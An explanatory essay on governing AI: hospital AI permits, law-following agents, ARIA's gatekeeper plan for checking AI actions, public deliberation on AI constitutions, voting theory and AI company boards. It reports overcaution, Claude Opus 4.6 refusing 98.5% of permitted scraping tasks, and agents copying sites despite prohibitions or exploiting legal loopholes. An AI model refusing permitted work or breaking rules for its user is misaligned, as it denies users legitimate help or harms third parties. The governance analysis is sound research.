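The regulator must also decide what happens when a check fails. Switching off the X-ray system is fairly safe, because radiologists are reading the scans anyway. Switching off software that controls a patient's ventilator could kill the patient, so that system should complete its check before anyone connects it, and if its permit is revoked, staff should have time to move the patient to another machine. The rules should also tell the hospital in advance what to do if a network fault makes the revocation list unavailable.

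### Agents that refuse to break the law

A permit can cover one defined job, but a general-purpose agent may face thousands of legal questions that nobody listed in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose *law-following AI*, agents designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out legal ones. They contrast these agents with an "AI henchman", which serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever that benefits the user. A henchman might still obey most laws to avoid getting caught, as a drug smuggler obeys the speed limit.

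O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal for law-following AI agents relies on AI's ability to read ordinary legal language, so nobody would have to translate every statute into code. They give priority to the core of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and would let an agent take some legal risks rather than require it to follow every law perfectly. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which reviews the proposal, explains that it builds on the familiar idea that people acting on someone else's behalf keep their own duty to obey the law.

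The case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest for agents that work for governments. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a prison warden who wants to punish a prisoner fakes a note telling the pharmacist to withhold the prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal law. If an AI warden does the same, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a "person" under that law and the state may be immune. A human official may also refuse an illegal order for fear of prison, which an AI agent does not have. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require government AI agents to demonstrate that they follow the law before they are deployed.

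When the law is unclear, an agent could rely on its own reading or predict what a court would decide. Prediction ties the agent to a public institution and makes eccentric readings less likely. But it offers little guidance on rules that never reach a court, including many that bind the executive. The agent also should not count an act as legal just because it could hide the evidence or persuade the president to grant a pardon.

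One advantage of designing AI agents to obey the law is legitimacy. An AI company that builds in its own moral views imposes them on everyone who uses its product, whereas in a democracy elected representatives make the law and courts settle disputes about it. That argument fails under a dictatorship, where an agent that strictly obeyed the law could become a tool of repression. O'Keefe and colleagues list this among the problems they haven't solved.

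Another problem is that nobody knows how to guarantee that an advanced agent will follow any set of rules. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six agents by asking them to copy pages from 1,626 popular websites whose terms or instructions to automated visitors prohibit it. Given a plain request, most of the agents complied with the prohibition less than 5% of the time. When the prompt included the legal text, the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied more than 70% of the time. With a strong legal warning added, the best agent complied about 86% of the time.

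These models were from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Breaking a website's terms is also far from the core of criminal law, and human participants complied about as rarely as the agents. Still, the results show that an agent able to read a rule won't necessarily apply it. Compliance scores can also be misleading. When the request told agents to ignore the websites' rules, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 99.7% of the time on sites that prohibit copying, but it also refused 98.5% of the time on 269 sites that don't, so its high score mostly reflected a tendency to refuse regardless of the site's rules.

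Even perfect obedience to the law might not be enough to prevent harm. Crimes often depend on intent, which is hard to establish for an AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that an action can be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI does it at superhuman speed or scale. A law-following agent would also have a reason to search for loopholes, and might exploit one many times before a legislature could close it.

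In August 2025 more than 40 scholars met in Cambridge to discuss law-following AI. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some worried that giving legal duties to agents would distract attention from the companies that build them. Others thought it unworkable to impose duties without rights, since a fair hearing might require someone to speak for the agent. The first worry seems more pressing. If an agent breaks into a booking system, the system's owner needs compensation from someone with money, so any duty placed on the agent should add to the developer's liability and never replace it.

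### Enforcement without a second look

Software that caps a car's speed can't make an exception for a driver with a sick child in the back seat, as a police officer could, unless someone anticipated the case. The workshop's participants noted that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Strict automatic enforcement could also give rarely used rules effects that legislators never intended.

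Automatic prevention can also make rules harder to challenge. Someone who breaks a bad law can argue in court that it is invalid or doesn't apply, and such cases sometimes change the law. If software makes the act impossible, there may be no case to bring. Mistakes also spread quickly, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one judge's unusual ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, and suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges could hear such disputes.

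Human discretion can also harm people, however. An officer who excuses one driver may fine another because of his race, and an automated check that treats everyone alike would be fairer. But the check can also discriminate if it relies on a misleading proxy, as the workshop's participants warned. Its effects also depend on whom it restrains. If a government's AI agent refuses a warden's unlawful order to withhold medicine from a prisoner, the prisoner loses nothing, and the warden can go to court if she thinks the order was lawful. If software cuts off a citizen's benefits, the citizen has to go without the money while appealing.

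The best reason for prevention is the risk of irreversible harm. For most other rules, recording what happened and letting a person decide preserves more of the discretion and right to appeal that make enforcement legitimate. Where a computer can refuse, the people affected should be able to learn which rule it applied and reach someone who can overrule it in time. In the hospital example, this means the doctor on duty can keep a system running for a patient who depends on it and explain the decision to the regulator the next morning.

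## Turning public judgments into safety specifications

In the hospital example, someone had to choose the 95% detection target before a laboratory could test software against it. The British agency ARIA has funded some of the most direct work on how the public could make such choices in a form a computer can check.

### The gatekeeper plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which started in 2024, set out to build *gatekeepers*, systems that check the actions of other AIs. In ARIA's plan, a gatekeeper needs a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how some part of the world behaves, and a *safety specification*, which defines what must or must not happen there.

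For example, an AI might schedule a country's power stations. The world model describes demand, weather and equipment failures, including how uncertain each is. The specification might require the chance of a blackout in more than 100,000 homes to stay below 1 in a million per day. The AI has to supply a proof that its schedule meets this limit according to the world model. If the proof fails, a simpler backup system runs the grid. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the grid's operators can check it instead of trusting the AI that wrote it.

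They do have to trust the world model and whoever chose the limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, and that if it does, the chance of a blackout is 1 in 100. The real risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, even though the proof contains no mistake.

In October 2024 ARIA offered £3.4 million for research on that choice. It wanted better ways for the public to deliberate about acceptable risk, mathematical methods for finding compromises between people whose goals conflict, and ways to hold the organisations that build such systems accountable. ARIA funded six teams. Two work on law-following AI and privacy-preserving verification, and a third works on governance inside AI companies. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute lead a project on better formal models of society. Markus Brill leads one on combining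 people's conflicting safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads one on writing specifications through public deliberation.

Brill's team has published a substantial theory of when society can be said to consent to an option. Ovadya's foundation says on its *Adoption* page that it designs and coordinates deliberative processes for defining formal specifications, but the page gives no results. ARIA's own 2026 accounts of the programme don't describe any gatekeeper running on a specification that the public helped write.

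The programme had changed by then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained that the agency had cancelled an £18 million strand to develop specialised machine learning for gatekeepers because he expected ordinary frontier models to have most of the necessary abilities soon. The money went to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA later dropped a planned round of applications in areas such as energy and moved its demonstrations towards cybersecurity. By December 2026 it was inviting proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs.

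The original plan was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers. Such agreement matters because a gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally powerful model without one. In May 2026 ARIA judged timely international agreement less likely and turned to making society more resilient. The move to cybersecurity probably also makes public deliberation less urgent for the programme, since people disagree far more about how much to pay to avoid a blackout than about whether a firewall should keep intruders out. ARIA still lists the public's role in setting specifications among its aims, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

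### How an assembly reaches a judgment

Most organisers of a citizens' assembly follow roughly the same steps:

1. They invite a large number of people at random, then draw members from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education.
2. Experts and campaigners with different views brief the members and answer questions.
3. Members discuss the issue in small groups, with facilitators who try to keep a few people from dominating.
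4. The members draft recommendations and vote on them.

Random selection makes it harder for lobbyists and enthusiasts to take most of the seats in an assembly, although people can still decline the invitation. An assembly's vote shows what a mixed group concluded after hearing the arguments, but the group is too small to work as a poll. If 24 of 40 members support a proposal, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the vote can't show that most of the public would agree. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an attempt to get both kinds of evidence in French-speaking Switzerland, where a survey of 734 residents accompanied an assembly of 40 citizens who wrote 20 proposals.

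Polis, an online tool, lets far more people take part but requires less of them. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others. The software groups participants who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports.

### A constitution from 38,252 votes

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used Polis to write a public version. They recruited 1,002 American adults, who cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements they considered irrelevant, leaving 275 statements.

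Polis found two groups of voters, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers scored each statement *s* by multiplying the share of each group *g* that agreed with it:

score(*s*) = Π<sub>*g*</sub> P(agree | *g*, *s*)

A statement scores 0.81 if 90% of each group supports it. It scores only 0.38 if 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group support it, though more than three quarters of all participants agree with it. The researchers added statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

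*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly meets this objection, since a statement needs about 85% support in each group to pass. But it protects only the groups that the software finds. If 50 people in a group of 700 all reject a statement that everyone else accepts, support in their group is still 93%. The level of support needed also depends on the number of groups. With five groups, a statement with 85% support in each would score 0.44 and fail by a wide margin.

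Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about as well on language, mathematics and tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively instead of refusing to answer. The experiment shows that public input can produce a working model, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model follows the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely models trained on constitutions follow individual principles.

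This research did have a small effect on a commercial product. Anthropic reported in its 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added a principle, drawn from this research, about respect for disability rights.

### What other experiments changed

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit whose staff worked on the public constitution, has also run "alignment assemblies", which ask people what they want from AI. Its *Alignment Assemblies* describes a 2023 pilot with OpenAI in which about 1,000 Americans helped rank the risks that worried them most. The organisers intended the list to inform model testing and release decisions, but their intention is not evidence that it did.

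OpenAI ran a larger exercise itself, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot and ranked four possible answers to each. The company compared their rankings with those of a model it had told to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

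The 80% figure may overstate how closely the Model Spec matches people's views. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which might partly explain its agreement with people. Still, the exercise changed a specification that affects a very large number of users. OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others and set some aside because it disagreed with them in principle or found them impractical. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

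In a 2024 study in *Science*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI can help a group agree on a text. Their system, the Habermas Machine, read each member's opinion and drafted several possible group statements. It predicted how each member would rank the drafts, then used a voting rule to choose one. The members criticised the chosen draft and the system revised it. The study involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

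That is a modest advantage over the mediators, but software could serve thousands of groups at once. The system did not check facts, and the topics were British political questions, so the study didn't set rules for any AI. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation properly. Care is needed partly because whoever controls the AI mediator can influence which compromise the group sees.

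Agreement on words can also hide disagreement about what to do. Nearly everyone would accept "AI should be reasonably safe", but a gatekeeper can't check whether a system meets that standard. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that turning human intentions into statements a machine can check is not yet a mature engineering discipline. One of the statements Huang and colleagues used to start their discussion was that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. To make that checkable, somebody would have to list the communities, define their needs and decide how much everybody else should give up. An assembly that votes only on the sentence leaves those decisions to the engineers.

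### How many deaths, how often

Some public judgments are easier to express as numbers. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation use *societal risk curves*, also called F-N curves. *F*(*N*) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. A limit on it may take the form

*F*(*N*) ≤ *C* / *N*<sup>*a*</sup>,

where *C* sets how much risk people will tolerate overall and *a* sets how much rarer a large accident must be than a small one. With *C* = 0.01, the highest acceptable frequencies are as follows.

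| Deaths | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 100 a year |
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |

If *a* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If *a* is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which makes sense if losing 100 people at once is worse than losing them one at a time, perhaps because it can destroy a whole town. British safety guidance has used a line with *a* = 1, and Dutch rules for hazardous plants have used *a* = 2. Both choices are reasonable, and an assembly could debate which to apply to AI.

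The assembly would also have to say whether the limit applies to each AI system or to the whole country. Suppose each system is allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 100 people. If a country runs 1,000 such systems and their accidents are independent, it can expect one of these disasters about every ten years. A limit on the total national risk would avoid this, but someone would then have to divide the permitted risk among the systems, much as a government divides up pollution permits.

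*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that accepted risk thresholds already exist and that they grew out of Cold War analyses of nuclear systems. It accuses AI companies and AI safety organisations of replacing these thresholds with looser standards of their own and bypassing democratic processes. The argument is strong when a model takes over an existing job, such as controlling part of a weapon or a reactor, because there is no good reason to accept more deaths from the new controller than from the old one. It gives less guidance about a general-purpose model that millions of people use for unrelated tasks, since no existing threshold covers all of them.

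### Why nobody can draw the curve for AI

A limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. If a system runs for *T* years without an accident, we can say with 95% confidence that its accident rate is below about 3/*T* per year. Showing from experience alone that a 100-death accident happens less than once in 10,000 years would therefore take about 30,000 years without one.

Ten thousand hospitals could collect 30,000 years of experience in three years if their systems failed independently. But if they all run the same model, one hidden fault could affect every hospital on the same day, so their combined record provides much less evidence than 30,000 independent years would.

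Reactor engineers partly get around this by combining failure rates for pumps, valves and power supplies, which they can test separately. A frontier model has no comparable parts with known failure rates. Its accidents also depend on how people use it and on attackers, who target its weakest point rather than striking at random. The insurers' experience showed that even for reactors, an official estimate can be far too optimistic.

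*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls quantitative risk assessment for AI an important open research area and notes that better methods would reduce the need for large safety margins. Until those methods exist, a risk curve is more useful for recording what the public will tolerate than for certifying a frontier model. It may already work for certifying a narrow system such as the grid scheduler, where engineers have decades of data on equipment and weather.

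### When majorities go round in circles

If people still disagree after a discussion, someone has to combine their views. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) recommends drawing on social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. One of the field's oldest findings is that majority votes can contradict each other, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

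Suppose an assembly must decide which danger a new testing team should work on first. Its members fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Biological weapons | Hacking | Loss of control |
| B | Hacking | Loss of control | Biological weapons |
| C | Loss of control | Biological weapons | Hacking |

Groups A and C rank weapons above hacking, A and B rank hacking above loss of control, and B and C rank loss of control above weapons. Each option loses to one of the others by two to one. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chair can get any result by choosing which option comes last.

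The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no clever voting rule removes the problem entirely. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking. The rule can't meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
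- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but majority voting can still work when the rankings are more limited. If the options lie along a line, such as stricter and looser values of *C* in a risk limit, and each person prefers values closer to their own favourite, cycles can't happen. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative. An organiser choosing a single number can therefore use majority voting fairly safely. Majority voting is riskier when a specification trades off several things at once, such as deaths, privacy and cost.

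### Three policies and three ideas of fairness

Arrow's conditions also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose haulage companies and people who live near main roads must agree on when self-driving lorries may use those roads. Each group scores three policies, and both get 0 if they fail to agree.

| Policy | Hauliers | Residents | Sum | Product | Score of the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
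| Any time | 9 | 2 | 11 | 18 | 2 |
| Daytime only | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 | 5 |
| Motorways only | 2 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 2 |

Adding up the scores gives a tie between the first two policies. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the policy that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement,

(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>)(*u*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>),

where *u* is what a group gets from the policy and *d* is what it gets without a deal. That selects daytime only. So does a rule that makes the worse-off group as well off as possible.

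The rules differ in whether they require the two groups' scores to be comparable. Suppose the hauliers had used a scale ten times as large and scored the policies 90, 60 and 20. The sum would favour lorries at any time, and the worse-off rule would favour motorways only. The Nash product would still favour daytime only, because it doesn't compare one group's points with the other's. This is an advantage, since nobody knows how to measure whether a resident's 5 means as much as a haulier's 5.

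But the Nash product depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. If the law bans the lorries until there is a deal, residents might already have a score of 4, so they would reject the option of allowing lorries at any time, which gives them only 2. The product for daytime only would fall to 6 × 1 = 6, and motorways only would win with 2 × 4 = 8. If the lorries may run until someone restricts them, the hauliers have the stronger position. So a legislature that sets the default settles much of the bargain before talks begin. The product also gives the two groups equal weight, even if one has a hundred times as many members.

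### Consent and the minority veto

A gatekeeper may only need a set of acceptable actions from which the AI can choose, rather than a single best policy. Brill's team developed a theory for this case. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) asks each person how much they like every option and which ones they accept. It proposes three reasons to rule an option out: too few people accept it, it puts a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

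Their preferred rule for the first two reasons lets a group of objectors block an option that none of them accepts if

*k* / *m* > 1 − *b*,

where *k* is the number of objectors, *m* is the number of people who accept the option, and *b* is the share of all options that every objector likes better. Suppose 100 people consider ten options, and 80 of them accept one that the other 20 reject. Since 20/80 is 0.25, the 20 can block it only if they all like at least eight other options better, so it has to be among their two worst. A group of 45 facing 55 supporters can block an option if they all prefer just two others. Once more than half reject an option, it is always out. Small minorities can thus stop what they find worst without stopping everything.

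Dong and colleagues compared several rules on data about elections, kidney allocation, self-driving cars and AI answers to ethical questions, along with some synthetic data. In 50 of 319 AI cases and 37 of 60 kidney cases, majority rule let through at least one option that a minority should have been able to block. A purely proportional veto let through options that most people rejected in 52 of the AI cases and all of the kidney cases. The combined rule avoided both faults, as their proofs guarantee. These results show that the faults of simpler rules are common in practice, so the choice of rule matters.

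The theory assumes people report their views honestly, but a group that learned how the veto works could pretend to reject an option it merely disliked. The third reason is also debatable. If there is at least one option that everybody accepts, Dong and colleagues would rule out every option that anyone rejects. A policy that 99 people love and one rejects would then lose to a policy that all 100 barely tolerate.

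These methods work most easily with a short list of options, but an AI can behave in an enormous number of ways. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts approval voting and other methods to this setting by measuring what share of all possible behaviours a person ranks below a given one. The mathematics is useful but requires a good description of what each person wants.

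### Who writes the question

The chair of the divided assembly could choose the winner by choosing the order of votes, and organisers of real exercises have similar power. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired directly by Anthropic's constitution. They argue that these probably made little difference among 275 statements. Their moderation may have mattered more. For example, they removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity because the model had no way to do so. That was reasonable for training that model, but a participant might have wanted Anthropic to build a model that could report it.

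In *A shrinking path to safety*, a commentary for the Edinburgh Futures Institute, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger ask who gets to decide what safety means and which risks deserve priority. They recall that engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies for the average male body, and women died at higher rates. The cars met a specification that did not account for women. More deliberation about the pass mark for crash tests would not have helped unless people could also question which bodies the dummies represented.

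The public's choices can also come too late. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists stages at which people could have a say, including choosing the data, labelling it and deciding what to train the system to achieve. The earliest stage is deciding whether to build the system at all, and neither Anthropic's participants nor OpenAI's got to vote on that. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to decide how fast frontier AI should develop. Independence would protect the assembly's agenda, but companies would have no duty to obey the assembly unless governments gave it authority.

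*Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) grades such processes on a scale from consulting people to letting them decide. Both companies' exercises were near the consultation end, since each company chose the questions and decided what to adopt. The exercises did fairly well on giving reasons and poorly on authorisation when judged by the six questions for an overseer.

### Whether preferences are the right input

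ARIA's stated aim is specifications that are "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This takes more than asking people what they prefer. Someone who has never thought about a 1 in 10,000 risk may give the same answer when the risk is 1 in a million. Two people may also want different limits only because they disagree about the facts, such as whether a model could help make a virus. Averaging their limits satisfies neither, and they would do better to look at the evidence together. This is the main reason to prefer an assembly with a briefing over a quick survey.

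People who judge single cases can also miss effects on society. OpenAI's participants compared answers one at a time. A persuasive political message may look harmless in one conversation, but a model that writes millions of them could change an election. OpenAI gave this as a reason not to simply adopt participants' preferences. The reason is fair, but a company could also use it to overrule any result it disliked.

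*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper that ARIA's brief cites, argues that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected would negotiate. We expect a doctor to follow medical ethics rather than do whatever the average patient prefers. This approach fits narrow systems such as the X-ray reader. A general-purpose assistant has many roles, so its developer would need to say which standard applies when, and people could disagree about that too.

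Someone could also try to change an AI's values by manipulating the public's. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes this as an overlooked problem for any AI meant to match society's values. A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people could influence their views on chatbots and then cite those views in its specification. Selecting participants at random and giving them balanced briefings makes this harder, but can't undo years of influence.

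### People who can't attend

Huang and colleagues surveyed only Americans and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. OpenAI's participants had to read English. These choices had practical reasons, but they left out many people the models could affect. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that began publishing proposals in 2026, wants international AI governance to include global citizen deliberation, which could reach some of those people.

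No recruitment method can reach people who aren't born yet, though they may have the most at stake in an irreversible decision. Their interests can change which policy looks fair. In the lorry example, suppose that allowing lorries at any time would lock in a road system that later residents had to live with, and that those residents would score the three policies 1, 4 and 9. The sums become 12, 15 and 19, and the products 18, 120 and 144, so motorways only now wins under both rules. Daytime only still wins under the worst-off rule. But someone alive today would have made up the future residents' scores and so decided the result.

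Some institutions appoint an official or group to represent future generations. Wales has a commissioner for future generations who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions. In Japan, towns have run discussions in which some residents play people living decades later and negotiate with others who represent the present. These methods at least make someone argue for future people, but nobody can dismiss a representative for misjudging what those people would want.

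Giving these representatives votes in proportion to the people they speak for would be a mistake. If future people outnumber the living ten to one, a proportional veto would let the trustee for future people block about 91% of options. A power to delay irreversible decisions, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, would be easier to justify. It would keep options open for later generations without requiring anyone to guess how those generations would score them.

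## Boards, trusts and internal audit in AI companies

An AI company can hold back a dangerous model without anyone's permission. Some developers have set up trusts, foundations and committees in the hope that someone inside the company will insist on doing so when managers would rather release the model.

### Why a company might bind itself

Founders may want a governance structure that constrains their successors and future investors, even if they trust themselves. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the company's structure in 2023, argues that the usual rules push directors towards shareholders' financial interests. This pressure matters more when externalities are large, because the public has no contract with the company and can't charge it for the risks it creates. A company may also hope that a visible promise will attract staff or hold off stricter laws.

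In the example of the two companies and the costly test, a company that promised unconditionally to test would end up worse off. If A binds itself to test, B earns 10 by skipping and 9 by testing, so B skips and A gets 5 instead of the 6 it would get if neither tested. A does better by promising to test if and only if B does, because B then earns 9 by testing and 6 by skipping. This works only if B can check that A is keeping its promise and A cannot quietly drop it.

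A promise binds a company only as far as somebody can enforce it and the company can't easily amend it. A chief executive's blog post meets neither condition. A published safety framework has some legal force in California, but the company writes it and can revise it. A clause in the corporate charter is stronger, though whoever controls enough votes can change that too. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), expects the real test to come if the public benefit becomes costly.

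### What directors owe, and to whom

A *fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to act in someone else's interests. Directors ordinarily owe it to the company and its shareholders. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told ABC News that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum.

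A *public benefit corporation* is a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. If Twitter had been one, its directors could have considered more than the price. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, but the form expands directors' freedom more than it protects the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so someone harmed by Claude who owns no shares can't. At a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026, $2 million bought about 22,500 shares. Even when shareholders can sue, courts will normally accept any informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it.

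A *purpose trust* holds property for an aim instead of for particular people. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue a careless trustee. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, so holding its trustees to account depends largely on whom its governing document allows to enforce the trust.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board through a special class of stock that carries no right to profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally.

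According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote, which the founders can decide by themselves, elects the other three. One of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, so the trust can freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

The founders' power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that issuing new stock can't dilute the vote attached to their special share. If a majority of founders can't agree on how to cast that vote, it is split in the same proportions as the ordinary shares' votes. The vote disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80%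 of their equity. At the November price, each founder's remaining fifth would be worth more than $4 billion, so the pledge reduces their financial interest in the share price but doesn't remove it.

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. They must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. She therefore learns early who might join a trust that indirectly oversees her. One trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A rule barring trustees from such moves for a few years after leaving would make the trust's independence more credible, though his move doesn't show that he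 was lenient as a trustee.

Sources disagree about how much the trust can do directly. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article republished as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only a right to advance notice of certain major actions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, under the S-1, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The documents therefore suggest that the trust acts mainly by replacing directors.

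A vacancy can weaken that power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. One of them resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in October, as loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* on the forum LessWrong. That left three trust directors out of six, with the chief executive breaking ties, so the trust's appointees could not outvote the others for at least four months.

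### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a company to raise money. In October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it turned the company into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26% of the shares but kept the right to appoint all the company's directors and replace them at any time.

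A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can require the company to hold back a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not sit on the company's own board. On safety, the terms require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. This is stricter than the balancing that a public benefit corporation normally requires.

The weakness was that when the arrangement began, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so to discipline the company's directors they would have had to discipline themselves. The terms required the foundation to have only two directors who did not sit on the company's board within a year.

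| | How it could stop a release | Who could remove or overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive | Order a halt | The board |
| Anthropic's board | Order a halt or replace the chief executive | The trust, for four seats; the general vote, which the founders control, for three |
| Anthropic's trust | Replace its directors with people who would order a halt | Shareholders, with large enough majorities |
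| OpenAI's chief executive | Order a halt | The company's board |
| OpenAI's company board | Order a halt or replace the chief executive | The foundation |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Require a halt | The foundation's board |
| OpenAI's foundation board | Replace the company's directors | Its own members; attorneys general can ask a court to step in |

The officials in the last row are the only ones in the table who answer to voters. An attorney general can sue a charity that neglects its purpose, but would probably need months to prepare a case, while a company can release an AI system in a day.

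Anthropic wrote in 2023 that very large majorities of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company defends this as a safeguard in case an experimental design goes wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders hold a class of stock that carries votes only on limited matters. If he is right, the trust can restrain managers only as long as the staff allow it.

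### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which then had full legal control of the company, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Its statement said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and gave no examples. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them expected to profit from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

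OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman but could not make the decision last, because the staff and the computing power could go elsewhere. The board also weakened its position by giving so few reasons, which left employees, customers and officials who might have supported it unable to judge whether it was right.

A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Little evidence supports the common view that the crisis was a failed attempt to put safety first, so the crisis doesn't show that employees would revolt against a board that stopped a dangerous release and explained why. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing automated AI development might even support such a board.

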